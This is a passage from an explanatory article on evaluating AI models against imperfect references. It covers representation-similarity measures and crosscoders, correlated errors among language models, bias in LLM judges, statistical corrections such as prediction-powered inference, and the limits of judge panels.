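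The measure affects the result here for the same reason as in the two-feature example. On a standard set of photographs with detailed captions, agreement between image and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA. Three broad directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

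Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. When they ranked the models by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, recent models did not continue the earlier trend towards closer agreement with image models. The trend partly continued when they used simpler measures of language prediction.

Another challenge came from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić. Similarity scores can be higher by chance when networks are large, or when researchers compare many layers and report the best match. A correction compares the real score with scores obtained after shuffling one network's inputs. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the growth of CKA with model size, but the growth in shared neighbours remained.

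Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbours were also a coarse measure, since the lists covered about 1% of the collection. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question the CKA result instead. They show that the trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best-matching layer, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

Two papers from November 2026 suggest that poor captions explain part of the disagreement. A caption leaves out much of the scene, and language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same picture. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* found that correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of size. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that the link between alignment and model performance returns when the captions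 are clean and informative enough.

Comparisons between language models also need a control. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Untrained networks can't have learned anything about the world, so their similarity must come from their design and inputs. A score of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same things.

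*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. There is good evidence that separately trained models share a broad organisation, especially when they work with the same kind of data, but much weaker evidence that all capable models approach a single detailed representation.

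### Finding what one network has and the other lacks

None of these scores identifies the missing feature in the two-feature example. A crosscoder is a method for finding such differences. It builds on sparse autoencoders, which represent each state of a network as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature might correspond to a language, a topic or a behavior such as refusing requests.

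A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the standard version:

1. Give both models the same text and record their activations.
2. Convert the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. Use this list to reconstruct each model's activations. Every feature has one direction for model A and another for model B.
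4. After training, compare the lengths of the two directions.

If a feature's direction has length a in model A and b in model B, its relative length is a/(a + b). A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a value near 1 means only A has it, and a value near 0 means only B has it. In the two-feature example, an ideal crosscoder would give X's first feature a value of 1, because the reduced agent lacks it, and would give the second a value of 0.5. The evaluator can then work out what the reduced agent is missing from the inputs that activate the first feature.

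Each feature has a separate direction for each model, so the models' units don't have to match. But the standard method tends to find too many shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations makes better use of a limited dictionary than a feature that helps with just one. This bias matters most when the models are very different.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a conventional language model with one that uses only some of its parts for each word. It classed 18,940 features as shared and only 910 as specific to the second model, but concluded that the standard method overestimates shared structure in such cases. When researchers compare a model with a slightly retrained copy, the features' relative lengths in the two models usually fall into three clear groups. Here they did not, so the counts depend on the researchers'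 chosen boundaries of 0.3 and 0.7.

One remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for what the models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tested a version that reserves 10% of the features, gives them the same direction in both models, and lets them be active more often. These features can then account for most of the common structure, which leaves more of the dictionary free for differences.

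When a crosscoder finds a feature in only one model, the other model may still hold the same information as a combination of several features, or the crosscoder may have missed the feature there. An evaluator can test whether the other model lacks the information by using a probe for it, or by finding inputs on which the feature should matter and comparing what the two models do.

### Resemblance to a mistaken reference

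Suppose that X is the reference, and that its larger feature is a mistake and its smaller feature is correct. The mistake might be a Go program's confidence in a group of stones that its opponent is about to capture. An agent that has copied only the mistake gets a CKA of 0.97 with X, as before, while an agent that has only the correct feature gets 0.24. CKA is the same whichever network we call the reference, so it can't show which one is right. A crosscoder would identify the feature each agent lacks, but the evaluator would still need other evidence to tell which feature is the mistake.

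*Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models' representations agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Models trained on similar text may learn the same misleading patterns and so make similar mistakes, which also affects scores based on their answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the convergence argument. Two networks may respond to the same chance regularity in their data, so their agreement doesn't establish that either represents the real thing.

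Similarity to a reference is evidence of shared structure, but it is evidence of correctness only if the reference is correct about the matter in question, as the Othello board and the optimal coin predictor's counts are. If the reference is a large language model, an evaluator would have to check its accuracy on the same kinds of input before treating another model's similarity to it as evidence of knowledge.

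## What happens to a score when the reference makes mistakes?

Suppose an evaluator has 100 four-option questions and no answer key. The evaluator marks two agents by comparing their answers with those of a reference, which is right on 80 of the questions. Agents A and B both get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, for totals of 85 and 95.

On the 20 questions that the reference gets wrong, an agent loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one for giving the same wrong answer as the reference. Suppose A and B each score 80 on the other questions, and their wrong answers on these 20 match the reference's 60% of the time. A errs on 15 and gets credit for 9 of them, so it scores 89. B errs on only 5 and gets credit for 3, so it scores 83 and ranks below A despite answering 10 more questions correctly.

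| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and marked right | 80 | 80 |
| Right, but marked wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, but marked right | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong, and marked wrong | 6 | 2 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |
| Score from the reference | 89 | 83 |

B still scores higher than A if the agents' mistakes are unrelated to the reference's. A would be right on 68 of the 80 questions that the reference gets right. It would be wrong on 3 of the other 20 and match the reference's wrong answer on one of those by chance, for a score of about 69. B would score about 76. Both scores are far too low.

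Weaker agents can gain even more from shared mistakes. An agent that answers only 70 questions correctly, and also misses all 20 that the reference gets wrong, would score 82, almost the same as B. A copy of the reference would score 100 despite its 20 mistakes.

### Judge bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for the size of the error. Judge bias, JB, is the average score that the reference gives an agent minus the agent's true average score:

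JB = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

- b is the agent's true score, the share of its outputs that are right.
- p is the chance that the reference marks a right output as right.
- q is the chance that the reference marks a wrong output as wrong.

The first term is the credit given for wrong outputs, and the second is the credit withheld from right ones. For A, b is 0.85, p is 80/85 and q is 6/15, so the bias is 0.09 − 0.05, or +4 points. For B it is 0.03 − 0.15, or −12 points. If the bias were the same for every agent, the scores would be wrong but the ranking correct. Here the bias differs by 16 points between A and B, more than the true gap of 10.

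When each question has only two options, an agent that is wrong on the same question as the reference must give the same answer, so it earns credit for the mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking of agents then reverses completely if every agent is right wherever the reference is right and also on some other questions. A would score 95 and B 85, although B is more accurate.

Real agents also miss some questions that the reference gets right. In the four-option example, suppose the same share of each agent's mistakes falls on the 20 questions that the reference misses. The agents' order reverses once that share exceeds 62.5%. With two options, the threshold is 50%. The condition is plausible, since Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which the better of two classifiers was also better on most individual questions.

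When Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the reference answers for MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the order of the ten leading models of July 2024 changed a great deal, though it didn't reverse completely. The ranking was also poor when GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, were used to score imaginary models. Each of these was Claude Sonnet with some of its mistakes corrected, so it was strictly better than Claude Sonnet.

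Checking that the reference's verdicts usually match the truth does not rule out a biased score. The match rate counts all mistaken verdicts together, while the bias depends on how far the two kinds of mistake cancel out. In the example, the verdicts match the truth on 86 questions for A and 82 for B. A's 14 mistaken verdicts are split 9 to 5 and mostly cancel, while B's 18 are split 3 to 15 and mostly do not.

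Dorner and colleagues prove that if a reference's verdicts match the truth at a rate r, the bias in an agent's score can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, one agent's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and ranking them reliably could require more than 99% agreement for every model. This is the worst case, and most references will do better, but we can't tell how much better from the agreement rate alone.

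### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

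Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was 13.5 points higher. Some pairs with no known connection made almost identical errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

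Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as the reference for all the others. Every reference overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the example, because a weaker model has more mistakes that can match the reference's, and a stronger model gives more right answers that the reference marks wrong.

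Most of these models are now old, but studies from 2026 have found the same tendency in newer ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used a program to grade their answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, where 0 means the models err independently. It was only slightly higher for models in the same company's family than for models from different families.

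In October, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that models which got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper seems to average over questions, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged over pairs of models, so the 87% doesn't show that models have become more alike since 2025. The models also fell into groups by ability, not by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the grouping used plain agreement, which rises automatically with accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions.

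Some apparent shared mistakes may be faults in the test. All 15 models missed the same five of the 305 law questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute one of these failures to a document the models were not given, one to ambiguous wording and one to a point on which legal scholars disagree. If every model gives the same answer and the key gives another, someone should check the key.

Questions also differ in how tempting their wrong options are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. On some of the multiple-choice benchmarks, two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate chance agreement from the other models' wrong answers to the same question. This correction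 helps show whether two particular models are unusually alike. It doesn't fix an agent's score when the reference is faulty, because the agent gets credit for a wrong answer it shares with the reference whether or not other models would have chosen it too.

Models share errors in forecasting as well as on multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper puts their usual correlation at 0.1 to 0.3.

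### What a typical correlation does to the ranking

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two systems err at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err on the same question with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With Chen's 0.38, A and the reference would both err on about 8.4 of the 100 questions instead of 3, and B and the reference would both err on about 4.3 instead of 1. If shared errors still produce the same wrong answer 60% of the time, A scores about 78 and B about 82.

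The ranking is correct again, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to under 4. If A's and B's errors are equally correlated with the reference's, B stays ahead however high that correlation is. The original example reversed the order because A's errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the reference's and B's only 0.46. Typical shared errors make good agents look more alike than they are. They are likely to reverse a ranking when the true gap is small, or when one agent resembles the reference much more than another.

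Choosing a reference from a different company may not do much to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether fixed claims were true, and used probes to read the judgements from the models' internal states. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' error rates matter about as much as the correlation, so an evaluator who chooses a less accurate reference because it is unrelated to the agent may gain nothing.

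Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 false claims, both models accept the same 10 and also accept the true opposites of 6 of those. The check then proves that both models wrongly accepted at least 6% of the false claims. It can't detect the other four errors, where both models rejected the true opposite, because those look the same as agreement on the truth.

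### When the judge reads the answer

So far, the reference has answered each question itself, and the evaluator has compared its answers with the agent's. Most language-model judges instead rate the agent's output directly, so they can be used for essays, explanations and advice.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early test of using a language model as a judge, which has since become routine. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from travel writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

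The study also found that a judge can copy a mistake from the answer it is reading. In 20 comparisons based on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including on problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6, though it often repeated the error in the answer it was judging. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and then used its own solution as a guide, it failed 3 times. In the bias formula, reading a plausible wrong answer lowers q, which benefits every agent that writes such answers.

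GPT-4's choice could also depend on the order of the answers. Given two very similar answers in both orders, it was consistent only 65% of the time, and most of its inconsistent choices favoured the first answer. Evaluators can largely correct for this by trying both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. A preference for a particular kind of agent is harder to remove because it remains when the order is swapped.

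### Higher marks for similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. To measure resemblance they developed CAPA, which stands for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer to a question, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for two such models and 1 for complete agreement.

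In the opening example, if every answer is given with certainty, A's observed agreement with the reference is 0.89 and its expected agreement is 0.69, so its CAPA is 0.20/0.31, or about 0.65. B's CAPA is only 0.28. B would look fairly similar to the reference on plain agreement because both are usually right, but they overlap little beyond that.

The experiment used 9 judges, 39 evaluated models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model answered each question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in free text. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure true accuracy and similarity. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

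Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Much of the 0.84 correlation could arise because good models resemble good judges and also deserve high scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation that accuracy left unexplained. The effect was weakest for Llama-3.3-70B and strongest for some smaller judges, so a better judge seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

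Even the lower figures may overstate the effect, because they control for multiple-choice accuracy, and a model's free-text answers may be better or worse than that accuracy suggests. If models similar to the judge also happened to write better free-text answers, some of the remaining correlation would reflect the quality of those answers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

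All nine judges were openly available 2024 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that harder questions explained little of this. Chen's results and those of Tieman and Markou show that models still shared errors in 2026. However, these results cover how models answer questions, not how they mark other models, so they don't show how large the effect is for current judges.

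### Does a judge prefer its own work?

The most extreme case of similarity is a judge marking its own answers. The mistaken judgement that led it to write a wrong answer will probably also lead it to mark that answer as correct. A judge could therefore overrate its own answers even if it doesn't recognise them or prefer their style.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right that they are better. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

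One solution is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges place an answer third on average and the model places it first, the difference is 2. A strong model gets no penalty for writing good answers, because all the judges rank the same answer. This could also settle the doubt about the chess explanations described earlier, where GPT-5.6-Sol was the only judge and marked its own work. But the method relies on the outside judges being neutral. If they share a taste that the model lacks, the model will seem to favour itself even when it is impartial.

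*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of self-preference. A judge's own wrong answers tend to be on questions that are hard for it, where it may choose badly regardless of which model wrote the answers. The paper therefore measures how often the judge prefers its own inferior answer and how often it prefers an equally inferior answer from another model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference, which would exclude many cases where the judge chose badly just because the question was hard.

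A judge may also favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises several earlier studies that found this preference, even when judges had to follow a written rubric. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found no sign of it when GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash checked whether answers contained certain critical facts. GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than Qwen with every model, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna, which is from its own family. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of the facts in that model's answers, while Qwen found 82%. The preference may not have appeared because checking for a listed fact requires less subjective judgement than choosing the better essay. Qwen may also have been unusually generous to GPT-6 Luna, which would widen the gap.

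### As good as another person?

Defenders of language-model judges can reply that people are imperfect judges too. If GPT-4 agrees with a person about as often as another person does, replacing the person with GPT-4 seems to make the evaluation no worse. This argument is strongest when the evaluation measures people's preferences, because the judge then has no fact beyond those preferences to get wrong.

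The MT-Bench figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. The 85% agreement rate leaves out ties, and GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. On the opening questions, leaving out ties removed more than a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement was close to 100% when one model was much better than the other, but about 70% when they were evenly matched, which is when evaluators are most likely to need a judge.

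A bigger weakness is that people's departures from the majority view may cancel out while a judge's don't. Suppose each person departs from the majority on a random 10% of comparisons. Two people will then agree 82% of the time, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues measured. A judge that agrees with individual people 85% of the time must depart from the majority on only about 6% of comparisons, so it is more accurate than any one person. But if 100 people vote on each comparison, their random departures will almost never change the result. The judge's departures may all favour the same agent, which would raise that agent's win rate by about 6 points, and adding more questions wouldn't remove the error.

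People are not especially consistent either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked judges to compare answers in both orders. In the difficult version, one model had written all the answers, so they were close in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these cases. People tested in the same way were inconsistent in up to about a third of cases on complex tasks, so matching people is a low standard for close comparisons.

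A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that give nearly the same verdicts every time but are strongly biased toward answers in a particular position. The judge in Im's customer-service study was similarly consistent but passed almost everything.

Agreement can also be high because one verdict is common. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything will agree with a perfect marker 90% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which, like CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two judges in *Remembered as Brief* agreed on 81% of their verdicts about whether an answer disclosed that something was missing, but kappa was only 0.25 because they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

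The human verdicts may not measure the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how studies use SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at once on a scale of 1 to 5 and received a definition of fluency. Later studies gave language-model judges different definitions, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A judge's scores may correlate with the human ratings even though the two measure somewhat different qualities.

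A judge's overall agreement with people can't show whether it is fair to a particular agent. Kim and colleagues recommend using true answers to measure the error separately for each pair of judge and model. An evaluator who did this for A and B would find that the same reference adds 4 points to one agent's score and takes 12 from the other's.

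## Can a faulty reference be corrected?

An evaluator who has true labels for a few cases, such as experts' verdicts, can measure how far the reference is off and correct for it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents this as an alternative to building a better judge. The evaluator accepts that the judge is biased and removes the bias with statistics. The method, prediction-powered inference, takes its name from a 2023 paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. It has three steps:

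1. Score a large number of the agent's outputs with the reference alone.
2. Score a small random sample of other outputs twice, once with the reference and once with true labels.
3. Subtract the average difference in the small sample from the reference's average in the large one.

As a formula,

estimate = average reference score − average of (reference score − true score).

The second term estimates the judge bias. Agent B from the earlier example is right on 95% of questions but scores only 83% with the reference. Suppose the reference marks 10,000 of B's answers, and both the reference and experts mark 200 more. In the small sample, the reference's score minus the experts' score should be about −12 points, so the corrected score is about 83 − (−12) = 95%.

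That estimate is right on average, but it is less precise than one that ignores the reference. An estimate of B's score from the 200 expert verdicts alone would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the corrected estimate by about 2.9. B gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, so its true score varies little from one sample to the next. The reference gives a mistaken verdict on 18 answers in 100, so the difference between the reference's score for B and the true score varies much more.

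The remedy is to mix the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. For B, the best mixture gives the corrected estimate a weight of only about 8%. A mixture with the best weight is never less precise than the true labels alone, but how much it helps depends on r, the correlation between the reference's score and the true score across one agent's outputs. However many outputs the reference marks, it can multiply the value of the true labels by at most

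1 / (1 − r²).

If r is 0.5, 100 true labels combined with the reference give at most the precision of 133 true labels alone. To match the precision of 1,000, r would have to be about 0.95. For agent B, r² is about 0.02, so the reference reduces the number of true labels needed by about 2%. The reference passes 84% of B's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so a pass is weak evidence that an answer is right. For agent A, which has a true score of 85, r² is about 0.15 and the reduction is about 15%.

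### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

Dorner and colleagues studied a setting where every score is pass or fail and the evaluator picks the labelled cases at random. They proved that no other unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average, is more precise in this setting than this mixture. They also proved that r² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the agent is right. Such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

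For example, suppose an agent gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and the judge gives 5 mistaken verdicts. The most useful judge with that many mistakes would catch all 5 wrong answers and also fail 5 right ones. Half of the answers it failed would be right, r² would be 0.47, and 100 true labels combined with its verdicts would be worth about 190 true labels alone. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes for a judge to find, so the judge's false alarms matter more.

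A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving in true labels. For every agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100%, Dorner and colleagues found cases where r is zero, even though the judge's average score is exactly right. The evaluator doesn't know the judge is unbiased, and finding out takes as many true labels as measuring the agent directly.

They also calculated the largest possible saving on real data. On the MMLU exam questions, with each judge's own answers as the reference, the saving was below half for every pair of models, and often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. It was below half even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets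 its condition.

A judge can give more information by reporting a probability instead of a pass or fail. When Llama-3.1 405B, acting as the judge, reported probabilities on MMLU, the saving increased for every model. But it stayed below half for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and only slightly exceeded half for Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

The main exception is a task where checking is much easier than doing. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. A judge for such a task can be far more reliable than the agent, so the theorem does not apply. Plentiful training data could also make a specialised judge more reliable than the agent. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the true labels can be worth up to four times as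 much, and a tenfold gain requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many. The limit also matters less to a company choosing among cheap, weaker models, because a leading model may judge those well.

### Accepting a little bias

The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, so an evaluator might do better by accepting a small bias in return for more precision. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate an agent's failure rate along with how often the judge catches real failures and how often it wrongly fails good outputs. They use the human labels to restrict each of the judge's two rates to a plausible range. For example, if people found 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, the method would restrict the judge's catch rate to roughly 67% to 87%. More labels narrow the range.

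In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared difference between estimate and truth) by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't restrict the judge's rates. A version that first grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. They are useful but modest, since about 10% more labels would achieve the first reduction and about 40% more would achieve the second.

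If a fixed assumption about the judge is wrong, the resulting bias doesn't shrink as data accumulates, so a method without that assumption eventually becomes more accurate. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly fails good outputs matters most. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 3% of good outputs. An evaluator who used the judge's verdicts but assumed that it wrongly fails only 2% of good outputs would estimate a failure rate of 3.3%. If the evaluator's only mistake were to assume that the judge catches 70% of failures, the estimate would be 2.3%, even though that mistake is much larger.

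### A correction for one agent at a time

Reusing a correction would reduce the need for true labels, but a correction measured on one agent can make another agent's score less accurate. Applying agent A's correction to agent B would lower B's score from 83 to 79, further from the true 95. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this problem is general for agents that work in many steps, because a judge's error rates can depend on the record of actions it reads. The paper recommends correcting a score only when the labelled cases cover the agent being evaluated and the judge is informative, and reporting a range otherwise. It leaves tests on real agents with live judges to future work.

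The expert's labels may also be wrong. Suppose the expert fails 4 of B's 95 right answers and passes 1 of its 5 wrong ones. The expert then gives B a score of 92 instead of 95, and prediction-powered inference will converge on 92 no matter how many answers the expert marks. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, the evaluator has then measured the judge's agreement with a person, not with the truth. An evaluator who knows the expert's error rates can correct for them too, provided the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

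### Panels that fail together

An evaluator with too few true labels may instead combine several references by voting, as engineers have done with multiple versions of safety-critical software. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in a million runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But programs failed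 together far more often than independence would predict, with as many as eight failing on the same test, because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the same effect in a panel of nine language models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

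The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would give as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In the main test, the judges' average correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Five judges would give almost 2, and even an unlimited number at the same correlation could not give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

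Kohli repeated the test on two similar data sets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies. The last column gives the accuracy the panel would have had if its members had made mistakes independently, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
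| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tests and roughly tied with it on the fourth. Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that the judges were right. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them, though independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake.

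As in the studies described earlier, using judges from different companies did little to help. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of the shared "errors" in the sentence tests may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose. That can't explain the result on RewardBench, where the panel had the fewest effective votes, because the correct answers there don't depend on a vote.

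Panels are still useful when the evaluator has no true labels, because the evaluator then can't tell which judge is best and might choose a poor one. In the main test, the nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the panel's 72.0% was better than a judge picked at random would usually achieve.

### Estimating errors without any truth

It may seem impossible to measure a judge's accuracy without a single true label, but three judges are enough if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose they give pass-or-fail verdicts and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether or not the answer is good. The first and second will agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An evaluator who knows only these three agreement rates can work backwards. For each pair, let m be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first judge's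 accuracy is then

½ + ½√(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃) = ½ + ½√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.9.

The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies. It assumes that the judges are right more than half the time, because three judges who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other as often as three who were right at those rates.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general version for medical records, where several observers may record different answers about the same patient. It allows more than two possible answers, and an observer's error rate can differ from one answer to another. Researchers now use the method to combine labels from online workers. It alternates between two steps, according to Toloka's software guide *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. The first uses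 the current estimates of each worker's error rates to calculate how likely each label is to be the true one. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

The method assumes that once we know the true answer, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Suppose the second and third judges in the example share some mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of answers instead of 62%. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5, within the range Kohli found between pairs of judges.

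| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are unrelated | Estimate if the second and third share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 97% |
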